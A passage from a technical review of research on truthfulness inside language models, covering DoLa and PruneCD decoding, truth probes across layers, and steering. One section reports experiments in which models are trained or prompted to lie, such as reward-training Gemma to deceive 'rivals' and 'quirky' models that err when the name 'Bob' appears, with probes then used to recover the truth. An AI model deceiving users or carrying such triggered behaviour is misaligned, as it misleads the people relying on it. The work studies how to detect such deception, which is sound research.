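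With the softmax, only LLaMA-7B and Pythia improved substantially. On Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo, DoLa scored within 0.1 points of ordinary decoding, and all three did best with no threshold. The derivation predicts this when the premature layer's distribution is flat, because DoLa then returns the original probabilities.

The last column weakens the original explanation most. On LLaMA-7B, adding a constant to every logit raised MC2 about as much as DoLa without the softmax did, and raised MC1 from 25.7 to 31.8 per cent, close to DoLa's published 32.2. Because a constant contains no facts and favours no layer, the published multiple-choice gains are not evidence that late layers add facts. However, this control does not prove that DoLa's gain on LLaMA-7B had the same cause.

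Length bias also helps explain why MC2 rose so much more than MC1 in the original results. When the answers' totals are far apart, the answer with the highest total takes nearly all the probability, so MC2 becomes roughly the share of questions on which that answer is true. Since the MC2 lists contain several true answers per question, a rule that ignores truth will often pick one. This can make MC2 misleading. When Da Silva and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to 0.9 on Llama 2 7B, MC2 rose from 43.9 to 51.3 per cent even though the model got worse at picking the best answer, with MC1 falling from 28.9 to 24.0 per cent.

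The reassuring comparison of old and new scores in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* does not cover this bias, which comes from the scoring rule, not the models. The two-option format would be much less prone to it.

### Do true answers rise later than false ones?

Da Silva and colleagues also used the logit lens to track the probabilities of correct and incorrect answer tokens across layers on TruthfulQA. Both stayed low for much of the model, then began to rise at the same layer. In DoLa's motivating example, by contrast, Seattle's probability is high throughout and Olympia's catches up late. If neither answer leads before the rise, subtracting an early layer's predictions, as DoLa does, would not help separate them.

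The plots can't settle this, because two probabilities that both look like zero can still differ by a large ratio. If a layer gives Seattle a probability of 0.0001 and Olympia 0.00001, both lines appear to lie on the axis, but Seattle has a margin of 2.3 in log probability. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the entropy that Yu and colleagues measured makes such large margins unlikely on most prompts. Nobody has published the same measurement for the original LLaMA. Since DoLa improved LLaMA-7B even with the softmax, subtracting that model's early predictions must have removed something unhelpful.

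Da Silva and colleagues considered several reasons why models differ, and confirmed none of them:

- Newer models often have a second stage of pretraining on better data, which might push the rise in probability to later layers. But in OLMo, the only model whose intermediate versions they could examine, the late rise was already there after 100 billion tokens of training, and it looked the same at the end of the first stage as in the final model.
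- Differences in architecture, such as the number of layers, heads or vocabulary tokens, showed no clear pattern. Gemma 2 9B was unusual in giving its top token a probability of nearly 1 in the early layers. Its developers trained it to imitate a larger model, which may be the reason.
- The amount, quality and style of the training data may matter. Pythia and LLaMA-7B, the two models that gained, learned from 300 billion and one trillion tokens, while every other model with a published figure had at least two trillion.

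OLMo also counts against the most tempting explanation, the amount of training data, because its late rise appeared after fewer tokens than Pythia saw in total. DoLa's scores for these early versions of OLMo would have been a more direct test, but Da Silva and colleagues did not report them.

### PruneCD and the quality of written answers

Yu and colleagues keep the idea of subtracting a worse prediction, but produce it by skipping a few layers and running all the others. The skipped model still goes through its last layers, so its prediction is degraded without being flat. To choose the layers, they first find the half of the model whose removal does least harm to its general ability to predict text. Within this half, they remove one layer at a time and keep the three to eight whose removal lowers MC1 on TruthfulQA the most. The final score is

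score(*x*) = log *p*full(*x*) − *λ* log *p*pruned(*x*)

where *λ* sets the strength of the contrast. The pruned prediction had an average entropy of 2.27 and shared 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model. In their main example, the skipped layers were 6, 7, 9 and 12 of 32. As with LayerCake, the useful errors came from damage well before the last layers.

The first three columns below are for written answers to TruthfulQA by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All figures are percentages.

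| Method | Truthful | Informative | Combined | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 88.9 | 42.0 | 37.3 | 67.0 | 77.2 |
| DoLa | 79.1 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 67.3 | 78.2 |
| PruneCD | 92.8 | 85.2 | 79.0 | 67.5 | 81.4 |

DoLa's combined score rose by 15 points even though its answers became less truthful, because far more of them were informative. The same happened in the two smaller Llama models that Yu and colleagues tested. In the 1B model, the share of truthful answers fell from 73.4 to 57.3 per cent, while the informative share rose from 51.3 to 89.2. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, truthfulness barely changed and informativeness rose by 15 points.

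PruneCD improved both, but part of its gain comes from how the model declines to answer. The prompt tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is certain. With PruneCD, the model often adds a short reason for its uncertainty, and the automatic judges rate the reply informative as well as truthful. On TriviaQA, where a model must produce the right answer, the gain was half a point. The 4-point gain on GSM8K is more impressive, but GSM8K tests school mathematics rather than recall of facts.

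A flat premature prediction cannot change the model's first choice, so DoLa's large effect on these written answers is odd if its premature predictions were as flat here as on TriviaQA. One possible cause is a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Both Chuang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues used a penalty of 1.2 when generating text with DoLa. In Hugging Face's software, the penalty also applies to words in the prompt by default. The prompt here includes "I have no comment", so the penalty could make the model decline less often even without layer contrast. This is an inference, and it would fail if the ordinary decoding in the comparison used the same penalty. Chuang and colleagues varied the penalty for both methods on the two reasoning benchmarks, where it helped DoLa and hurt ordinary decoding, but they report no such test on TruthfulQA.

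### The gains that remain unexplained

On LLaMA-7B, an MC2 gain of 11 to 12 points and an MC1 gain of about 6 remain when the softmax is restored, so this form of length bias cannot account for them. Their practical value is doubtful, however, because Da Silva and colleagues got them only without the plausibility threshold. The threshold can be omitted when scoring fixed answers, but generating text requires it to keep out nonsense tokens. At the usual threshold of 0.1, MC1 was 25.5 per cent, slightly below ordinary decoding, and MC2 was 44.1. Chuang and colleagues report a threshold of 0.1, but their scores with the softmax (31.9, 52.2 and 28.2 for MC1, MC2 and MC3) nearly match Da Silva and colleagues' scores without a threshold (31.8, 52.0 and 28.0). Chuang and colleagues' published scores may therefore also come from a run without one.

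FACTOR shows the opposite pattern. On its news passages, LLaMA-7B scored 58.5 per cent with ordinary decoding, 58.8 with DoLa and no threshold, and 62.5 with a threshold of 0.1. The gain appeared only once the threshold was on. Da Silva and colleagues tested only this part of FACTOR and found changes of about a point or less in the newer models. On the Wikipedia part, Sakai and colleagues found larger gains:

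| Model | Wikipedia | News |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 60.5 → 63.3 | 74.0 → 74.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.6 → 64.6 | 75.9 → 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 → 67.4 | 75.6 → 75.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.5 → 61.6 | 68.9 → 69.4 |
| Phi-2 | 54.6 → 58.5 | 57.8 → 61.7 |

Gains of 3 to 5 points in five models are unlikely to be due to chance, given the 2,994 Wikipedia examples. If Sakai and colleagues followed DoLa's protocol, as they state, the omitted softmax cannot explain the gains either, because Chuang and colleagues left it out only on TruthfulQA.

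The threshold alone might explain the gains on FACTOR. If the premature layer's distribution is flat, DoLa keeps the original ranking of the allowed tokens but still subtracts 1,000 for each token that fails the threshold. The sentence with the fewest implausible tokens then usually wins. Since FACTOR's false sentences differ from the true one by small edits, a single implausible word may often be enough to identify them. To test this, researchers would have to apply the threshold without subtracting any layer. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) reports such a control for models that answer questions about images. The threshold alone raised their scores by about 2.5 per cent, as much as various contrastive methods did. It did so by making random sampling more like always choosing the top token. That mechanism cannot explain the gains on FACTOR, where the model samples nothing, but the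 result shows that a threshold can produce gains that researchers credit to the contrast.

The older models' gains on written answers are the hardest to explain in other ways. DoLa raised the share of truthful answers from 30.4 to 42.1 per cent for LLaMA-7B and from 37.3 to 53.4 per cent for MPT-7B. Length bias doesn't affect the result when a model writes its own answer. LLaMA-7B also didn't become more truthful by declining more questions, since it declined 2.9 per cent of them without DoLa and 0.6 per cent with it. The repetition penalty may have contributed by discouraging answers that echo the question. Subtracting an early prediction may also weaken stock phrases, which would help on a benchmark full of popular misconceptions even if the late layers had no special role in supplying facts. Running ordinary decoding with the same penalty, and then DoLa with only the word embedding as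 its premature layer, would show how much of the improvement depends on what the later layers add.

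## What do truth probes in the middle layers read?

Researchers also disagree about what truth probes detect, so the weak evidence for layer contrast does not show that the middle-layer view is right. Several properties, including truth, may distinguish the statements labeled true in a probe's training data from those labeled false. To find out which property the probe detects, researchers have to test it, without retraining, on data where these properties no longer coincide.

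| What the probe may read | Should still work on | Should fail on |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement is true | Negations, new topics, prompts that tell the model to lie | Facts the model lacks |
| The answer the model is about to give | Questions the model answers correctly | Questions the model answers wrongly, on purpose or by mistake |
| Familiarity with the subject | Errors about obscure subjects | False answers about famous subjects |
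| Surface features of the wording | Text in the same format | Negations, paraphrases and new formats |

Wording matters for probes that learn from a single benchmark. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA, as Li and colleagues did for ITI. It classified 82.3 per cent of held-out TruthfulQA examples correctly but only 54.4 per cent of examples from eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50. When they trained on more than 40 datasets instead, accuracy on new kinds of task rose to about 70 per cent, even with an average of only ten examples per dataset. Adding different datasets helped far more than adding examples, which suggests that some shared signal exists and that a probe trained only on TruthfulQA mostly misses it.

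Even so, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that probes got worse after superficial changes to the text, across model families and probing methods. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile such results by proposing that a model may have some truth directions that work across many domains and others that work in only one.

### Why early probes fail on negations

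*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained a probe at every layer of four models, using the model's internal state at the end of a finished statement. It measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true example scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that scores every false example above every true one gets 0.

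In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4. But on negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked true negations below false ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

To explain this, Poulis and colleagues used a model of the internal states that Bürger and colleagues had proposed in 2024:

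*h* = *μ* + *τ* · *t*general + *τ* · *p* · *t*polarity

Here *μ* is an average state, *τ* is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction separates true from false in both kinds of sentence. A state's position along the polarity direction depends on the product *τp*, which is +1 for "Paris is in France" and also for "Paris is not in France", which is both false and negated. That position therefore shows whether the city is in the country, whether or not the sentence contains "not".

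A probe that sees only affirmative statements cannot separate the two directions, because *p* is always 1. If it learns their sum, a short calculation gives the difference between its scores for true and false negations:

(*t*general + *t*polarity) · 2(*t*general − *t*polarity) = 2(|*t*general|² − |*t*polarity|²)

The probe works on negations if the general direction is longer than the polarity direction, and gives reversed answers on them if it is shorter. The measurements fit this well. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38 per cent of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10 per cent. At layer 12 each explained about 33 per cent, and after that the general direction explained more than the polarity direction.

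Poulis and colleagues say the early probes capture surface features. That seems too dismissive, since a model cannot link Paris with France from the form of the sentence alone. The early layers seem to have retrieved the association but not yet applied the "not", much as Marks and Tegmark had suggested. If the test had included no negations, a probe at layer 8 would have appeared to detect truth.

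The result also weakens claims based on a single layer. Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12 and found that truth occupied a two-dimensional space, but in this model layer 12 is where one direction is replacing the other. The best layer also depends on the statement. For sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", the AUROC at layer 12 was still only about 0.65, and good probes appeared in much later layers. Statements that required counting the cities in a list of five also became readable late, and even at layer 25 their AUROC was 0.82.

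At the same layer, a probe trained only on one-step sums classified the simple, negated and joined statements about cities with a mean AUROC of 0.96. So a truth signal that covered both arithmetic and geography was present more than three-quarters of the way through the model. The usual finding that truth becomes readable a little before the halfway point may hold mainly for sentences that require only a lookup.

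The directions that probes find also depend on the instructions in the prompt. When the team put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and trained new probes, the directions for simple facts were almost perpendicular to those of the earlier probes.

### Truth or the planned answer

Telling a model to lie should show whether a probe reads the truth of a statement or the answer the model plans to give, because the two become opposites. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) had models label statements "True" or "False" under prompts that asked for honest answers, deceptive answers, or just a label. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mostly obeyed. It labelled 97 per cent of simple affirmative statements correctly under the honest prompt and 10 per cent under the deceptive one.

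Long and colleagues trained probes on the states at the answer position to predict the label that the prompt called for. The probes succeeded under all three prompts, with accuracy peaking near layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. They conclude that the factual signal persists under deceptive instructions and that later layers change which word the model outputs, though they add that probes cannot prove this.

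Their design cannot support even the first half of that conclusion. They trained separate probes for each prompt, and under the deceptive prompt the correct label was the opposite of the truth. A probe could therefore classify these examples equally well by using a direction that represents the planned answer or by flipping the sign of one that represents truth. If a single probe had predicted the requested label under all three prompts, that would have been evidence that it read the planned answer, since the truth of a statement does not change with the prompt.

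Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game to separate the two. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite, and in tests it gave rivals a false answer every time. With allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could be reading either. With rivals they are always opposite, so the two AUROCs must add up to 1:

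AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the true value

At the final layer, the ally-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true value when tested on rivals, and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. The states still encoded the true value, since a probe trained on both allies and rivals recovered it perfectly. In earlier layers, the ally-trained probe also recovered the true value perfectly. The same training data therefore produced a truth probe in some layers and a planned-answer probe in later ones.

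Because the prompt states the secret value, the probe may only have read a copy of the input. Jayabahu also tested an instructed version of the model on prompts where it had to work out the value by comparing two numbers. On these prompts, a probe trained on both kinds of user did no better than guessing up to layer 16 of 42, and then its score rose to 1.000, so it was not just reading a word copied from the prompt. However, the instructed version lied less reliably.

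An earlier study, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023), used errors that look more like ordinary mistakes. It trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In addition problems, for example, the Bob version accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. In the middle layers, probes trained only on Alice's prompts usually still indicated the correct answer on Bob's prompts, but they became less predictable in later layers. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the AUROC gap between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those in its training data.

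These experiments give the middle-layer view its best support, because the probes kept tracking the truth when the output did not. But the model's planned answer may already be readable at the same depth. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) asked the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B to classify 85 coherent, contradictory or otherwise puzzling statements. A probe for whether a statement was actually coherent peaked at a balanced accuracy of 0.79 in layer 18, while a probe for the verdict the model was about to give peaked at 0.92 in layer 17. The comparison is tentative because the model judged only 12 statements coherent, but it agrees with Rana's finding that answer centroids follow the answer a model gives, right or wrong.

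### Signals about the model's own answers

In ordinary use, nobody tells the model to lie, and its errors are harder to separate from what it knows. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) let models answer freely, marked each answer correct or incorrect, and trained probes to predict those marks from activations at every layer and many token positions. It uses the term "exact answer" for the part of a response that states the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The table gives AUROCs for TriviaQA.

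| Signal | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the end of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Probe at the end of the whole response | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Lowest logit within the exact answer, no probe | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Probes usually worked best in the middle layers or later. A probe at the end of the question is applied before the model has written anything, so it predicts whether the model will answer correctly, possibly by detecting that the subject is well known. The signal is clearer at the exact answer, but it is available only after the model has produced that answer.

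Orgad and colleagues also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others, using ten datasets in all. Most of the transfer was no better than what they could get from the logits alone, except between tasks that needed similar skills, such as different sets of trivia questions. This is evidence against a single truth signal that serves every task. Within a task, however, the probe found information that the output did not reveal. The team sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select one. On some kinds of question where the model's answers did not favor the right one, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over the usual selection methods.

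Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this gap into a measure of hidden knowledge. For each question they collected right and wrong answers, scored all of them, and computed

*K* = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

In one example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Pairing each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The right answer had the higher probability in three of them, so *K* was 0.375. A probe on the model's internal states scored the right answer higher in all eight. The answer the probe ranked highest, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers.

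The full test covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, in three models. On average, the probe's *K* was 40 per cent higher than that of the best score based on output probabilities. The difference was 57 per cent in Gemma but 14 per cent in Llama 3 8B, where asking the model whether an answer was true worked nearly as well as the probe. For 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

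Familiarity with the subject cannot explain these rankings, because all the candidates for a question concern the same subject. General likelihood is a poor explanation too, since the probe sometimes ranked answers the model almost never gave above other candidates. The probe could still be detecting how strongly the model associates an answer with the subject, which often correlates with whether the answer is true.

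Choosing among the 1,000 samples with the probe raised accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. It would have reached 32.0 per cent if the researchers had added the right answer whenever it was missing. The models could recognise many answers that they could not produce, but recognising an answer is easier than producing one. Gekhman and colleagues used separate questions to choose the best layer for each probe and always supplied the answer before reading the model's state, so their result is weak evidence about the depth at which a model chooses an answer.

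### Recall or truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, and that this looks like a truth signal only because many errors occur when the model has nothing to recall. A model that knows little about an obscure person may guess a birthplace. But it may also wrongly say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it recalls a real and strongly learned association between the two.

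To separate these errors, the team ran 12,293 prompts through Llama 3 8B, which answered 3,506 correctly. They then blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output changed. They classed an error as associated with the subject if the output changed by more than the average for correct answers. This gave 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

In Llama, a probe on the last token separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated errors with only 0.69. In Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63. Page views of the subject's Wikipedia article, which contain no information about the model's internal state, gave 0.87 and 0.48 in Llama. Much of the probe's success on unassociated errors could therefore have come from detecting obscure subjects.

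This is awkward for the middle-layer view, because its central examples are errors of association. A model wrongly answers "Seattle" to a question about Washington State because the two are so closely connected. In the Llama test, 14 per cent of all answers about the most popular subjects were associated errors. The model was also trained, separately for each type of error, to decline questions it would get wrong. It then declined 82 per cent of the questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 33 per cent of those that led to associated ones.

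Cheang and colleagues partly built this overlap into their data by selecting associated errors that depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. But the two groups also resembled each other in separate tests that corrupted the states at the subject's name. A more serious limitation for the question of depth is that they probed the last token only at the final layer. The AUROC of 0.69 is also well above chance, so some information about correctness remained.

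The conflict with Gekhman and colleagues may also come from where in the text the probe is applied. Before an answer exists, a probe can detect whether the model has anything to recall. Once a candidate answer is in the text, the model can compare it with what it has stored, and the probe can detect the result.

Even then, the comparison does not always happen. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the answers of 12 models and then blocked attention to the key words of the question. The probe's prediction changed sharply for some answers but barely moved for others, even when the model was given only the answer, without the question. A prediction that stays the same without the question cannot depend on whether the answer fits the question. These answers tended to be about less popular subjects and were less often correct. For well-known facts,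 the prediction usually did depend on the question, as a truth signal must.

Probes may instead read the model's own opinion of its answer. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) sampled several answers per question from four models and asked each model whether its answer was correct. Lu then compared wrong answers that the model endorsed with right answers that it rejected. Directions computed from correctness labels in mathematics ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher when applied to questions about film actors. Directions computed from the film-actor questions did the same in mathematics, so the rankings matched the model's opinion rather than the facts in all eight comparisons.

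The cause is similar to that of the failure on negations. Correctness and self-judgement usually agree in the training data, so the probe learns a mixture of the two and follows the stronger part when they conflict. When Lu estimated the parts separately, only self-judgement transferred reliably, a pattern that developed across the middle to late layers. The test included only confident judgements on questions that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, so it cannot show how common such conflicts are. The result means that a correctness probe can be confidently wrong along with the model, though this is not a problem if the probe is meant only to reveal what the model takes to be true.

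In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) found a similar effect in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, where a correctness probe scored wrong answers higher after the model repeated them. The effect did not replicate on held-out questions in four other models.

### From a readable fact to a settled answer

A probe at the end of a statement measures how much processing the model needs before it can evaluate text it has already read. It doesn't show at which layer the model chose that text.

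A successful probe at the answer position shows that the information it reads has reached that position by that layer. In Jayabahu's main game, a model always lied to rivals, yet the true value was readable from layer 4 to the last layer, without fading after the middle. A readable true value therefore did not settle the answer at any depth. Mallen and colleagues found that a probe trained with the correct labels could read the truth from the final layer almost as well on Bob's prompts as on Alice's (0.862 against 0.867). A truth probe may transfer best in the middle layers only because truth and planned output are easiest to separate there.

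A probe that predicts the model's answer gives more direct evidence of where the model settles on it than a truth probe does, provided that researchers test the probe on questions the model gets wrong. If Olympia (correct) and Seattle (incorrect) were both readable at layer 15 and the model then answered "Seattle", a truth probe would detect the correct answer and an output probe would predict the incorrect one, and both results could be accurate. Neither probe would show whether later layers could still reverse the margin between the two answers. Testing that requires interventions like Rana's and Agarwal's.

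## Is the easiest layer to read also the best layer to change?

In the middle-layer view, truthfulness is both easiest to read and easiest to change in the middle layers. ITI does not separate the two, because it steers the attention heads whose probes are most accurate. But a probe's accuracy depends on whether a layer holds information that separates true answers from false ones, while steering's success depends on how later layers process the change. Even if a probe could distinguish Olympia from Seattle at every layer from the tenth to the last, steering might affect the answer at only a few of them.

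### Readability levels off

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested both reading and steering at ten depths in three models. For reading, they appended true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions and probed the residual stream at the last token. For steering, they added the mean difference between the activations for true and false answers at the same layer, from the answer position onwards. They measured the resulting change in the margin, here the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one. The table gives the AUROC of the best probe and the change in the margin at seven of the depths.

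| Depth | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.886; −0.016 | 0.874; 0.063 | 0.821; 0.014 |
| 0.31 | 0.946; 0.455 | 0.932; 0.269 | 0.927; 0.246 |
| 0.38 | 0.958; 0.427 | 0.938; 0.308 | 0.947; 0.368 |
| 0.44 | 0.960; 0.333 | 0.961; 0.600 | 0.968; 0.561 |
| 0.50 | 0.959; 0.194 | 0.966; 0.562 | 0.971; 0.381 |
| 0.63 | 0.948; 0.065 | 0.961; 0.121 | 0.959; 0.047 |
| 0.88 | 0.937; 0.011 | 0.945; 0.136 | 0.949; 0.033 |

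The AUROC for truthfulness varied by less than 0.03 within each model from three-eighths of the depth upwards. It varied by at most 0.04 for the study's two other concepts, sentiment and whether the model could answer a question. The best layers are hard to tell from their neighbours because their 95 per cent intervals overlap. In Qwen, the interval was 0.954 to 0.969 at layer 14 and 0.959 to 0.973 at layer 16. In Gemma, it was 0.961 to 0.975 at layer 21 and 0.964 to 0.978 at layer 24.

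The slight decline towards the top layers may be real. Llama scored 0.937 at layer 28, below the interval of 0.952 to 0.968 for its best layer, 14. These intervals are somewhat too narrow, though, because they treat several answers to one question as independent. Layer 28 was also about as readable as layer 8, which scored 0.931. Scores change only gradually across these layers, so treating the best one as the location of truthfulness implies too much precision.

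Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also found no middle peak in *DePass*. They trained a probe at every layer of six Llama and Qwen chat models, using the last token of truthful and misleading prompts. Accuracy rose with depth and often passed 90 per cent in the middle-to-late layers. However, on one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 3.3 per cent of questions correctly when the prompt contained false information, compared with 60.6 per cent when it contained none, so the late probes may have detected the answer the model was about to give rather than truth.

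Li and colleagues may have found a peak in the middle layers because they probed individual attention heads. A head's output shows what that head adds at its layer, while the residual stream also keeps what earlier layers added. If middle-layer heads write most of the truth signal and nothing later erases it, probe accuracy will peak in the middle for heads and level off for the residual stream. This doesn't explain why Adarsh and colleagues found a middle peak in the residual stream at the answer position.

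### The best probe is a poor steering vector

The choice of direction matters as well as the choice of layer. Earlier studies had compared a trained probe with the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between two such extremes:

*w* ∝ (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹ Δ*μ*

Here Δ*μ* is the mean difference, *I* is the identity matrix, and Σ is a covariance matrix that describes how the states vary among true answers and among false ones. A small *λ* gives less weight to the parts of Δ*μ* along which the states vary widely for reasons other than truth, and a very large *λ* makes *w* point along Δ*μ*.

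Suppose true and false states differ by 1 on average along each of two axes, and the variance within each group is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. With *λ* = 0, *w* is proportional to (1/9, 1), so the noisy first axis gets only a ninth of the weight of the second. With *λ* = 100, *w* is proportional to (1/109, 1/101), so the two axes get nearly equal weight. Giving the noisy axis little weight helps a classifier, but moving a state along the second axis alone makes only part of the change from false to true.

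A fair comparison also has to account for how much steering along each direction disrupts the model's unrelated predictions. Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the steering strengths so that every direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same amount, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. At a depth of 0.44, steering along the best truthfulness probe moved the answer margin only 21 to 64 per cent as far as steering along the mean difference. The contrast was sharpest in Gemma, where the mean difference was little better than guessing as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.596, yet steering along it worked well.

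Across the layer sweep, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, though the two ranges overlapped in a few of them. This is stronger evidence than the earlier comparisons because it covers three model families and rules out the possibility that the mean difference works better only by disturbing the model more.

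### Steering truthfulness does peak

The effect of steering, the second number in each cell of the table, peaks clearly at layer 10 in Llama, 14 in Qwen and 21 in Gemma. At Llama's best layer, steering multiplied the probability of the true answer relative to the best false one by about 1.6 (*e*^0.455). At layer 28, the factor was only about 1.01, although truthfulness was still easy to read there.

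Choosing a layer by probe accuracy would have worked fairly well in these models. Of the ten layers, the one with the highest probe accuracy gave 73 per cent of the largest steering effect in Llama, 94 per cent in Qwen and 68 per cent in Gemma. But one could hardly have predicted from the probe scores that steering would fail in the upper layers.

Weaker pushes don't explain the late decline, at least in Llama. Each layer had its own limit on side effects, and layer 28's was nearly five times as high as layer 14's. The choice of direction explains part of the decline. At Qwen's layer 20, a direction between the probe and the mean difference moved the margin by 0.302 on held-out questions, while the mean difference moved it by 0.125. The larger shift is about half of what steering achieved at layer 14, so Qwen's later layers respond more to steering than the table indicates.

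The sweep also has no random-direction control, so it cannot show how much of each effect is specific to truth. And a change in the margin does not necessarily change the answer.

Steering at late layers can work well for concepts other than truth. Steering sentiment worked better at Llama's layer 28 than at any other layer tested, and in Qwen the effect also grew towards the top layers. Sadeghi and Becker measured the effect by the probabilities of words such as "great" and "terrible" after "Overall, the experience was". Steering at a late layer can directly raise the probability of "great", but the word that gives a true answer depends on the question.

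### Emotion in multimodal models

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested the link between reading and steering emotion in models that take text, sound and images. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes trained on sound or images and tested on text did best at the last layer, number 27. The researchers then steered the model towards joy and used a separate classifier to estimate the probability that each reply expressed joy. The table shows how much that probability rose.

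| Layers steered | Joy direction | 95% interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | 0.019 |
| 18 | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |

At the best probing layer, the joy direction did no better than a random one. Wang and colleagues report a 26-fold gap between the first and last rows, but that compares four pushes with one and divides by a number close to zero. Layer 18 is the fairer comparison. Its interval just includes zero, but a larger sweep of all 28 layers also found that joy was easiest to steer there, with an effect of 0.194. The effects were near zero in the first six layers and the last three.

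The probe curve in this model was also nearly flat at the top. It reached 95 per cent of its peak by layer 20, which was also the best steering layer when the team combined three emotions. The seven-layer gap between the best layer for reading and the best layer for steering therefore comes largely from choosing the exact peak of such a flat curve. Choosing the first layer close to the maximum would have worked well.

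That rule would not have worked in every model. In the 36-layer MiniCPM-o-4.5, probes performed best at layer 10, while single-layer steering worked best at layer 19. Steering four mid-to-late layers at once had no clear effect in that model (0.022, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.122).

For truthfulness, too, Sadeghi and Becker found late layers that were easy to read but hard to steer. The best layers for truthfulness were at depths of 0.31 to 0.44, earlier than the best layers for emotion, which were at 0.48 to 0.74 in the three multimodal models. Joy is also a quality of a whole reply, so the same push can strengthen it at every word, whereas correcting "Seattle" to "Olympia" requires a change that depends on the question.

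Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, likewise found that the best steering layer varies from concept to concept, so tests that fix one layer for every concept can mislead. They also found a measurement that helps predict the best layer. For pairs of prompts that called for opposite behaviours, they took the difference between the model's states at the answer position, then checked how similar the directions of these differences were across pairs. Layers with high agreement tended to steer well. Using this agreement to guide the search cut the number of trials needed to get within 5 per cent of the best result by about 40 per cent. Unlike probe accuracy, this agreement indicates whether one shared push would suit many prompts, which is close to what steering needs.

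### A change that fades

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) tracked how the effect of steering changes through a model's later layers. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rate how happy or sad a story was, and trained probes to predict the ratings. Adding the probe's weights at layer 8 raised the happiness reading, but the effect faded within a few layers and the ratings did not change. When they steered layers 7 to 14 together, the effect lasted to the output. When they used the mean difference instead of the probe's weights, steering a single layer was enough.

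Bigelow and colleagues conclude that later layers correct the change. But the added vector may instead remain in the residual stream without later layers using it. The probe reading could still fall in that case, because the probe at each layer reads a different direction. Under either explanation, a failed attempt at one layer with one direction does not show that the layer is useless for steering.

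### Locating a fact and editing it

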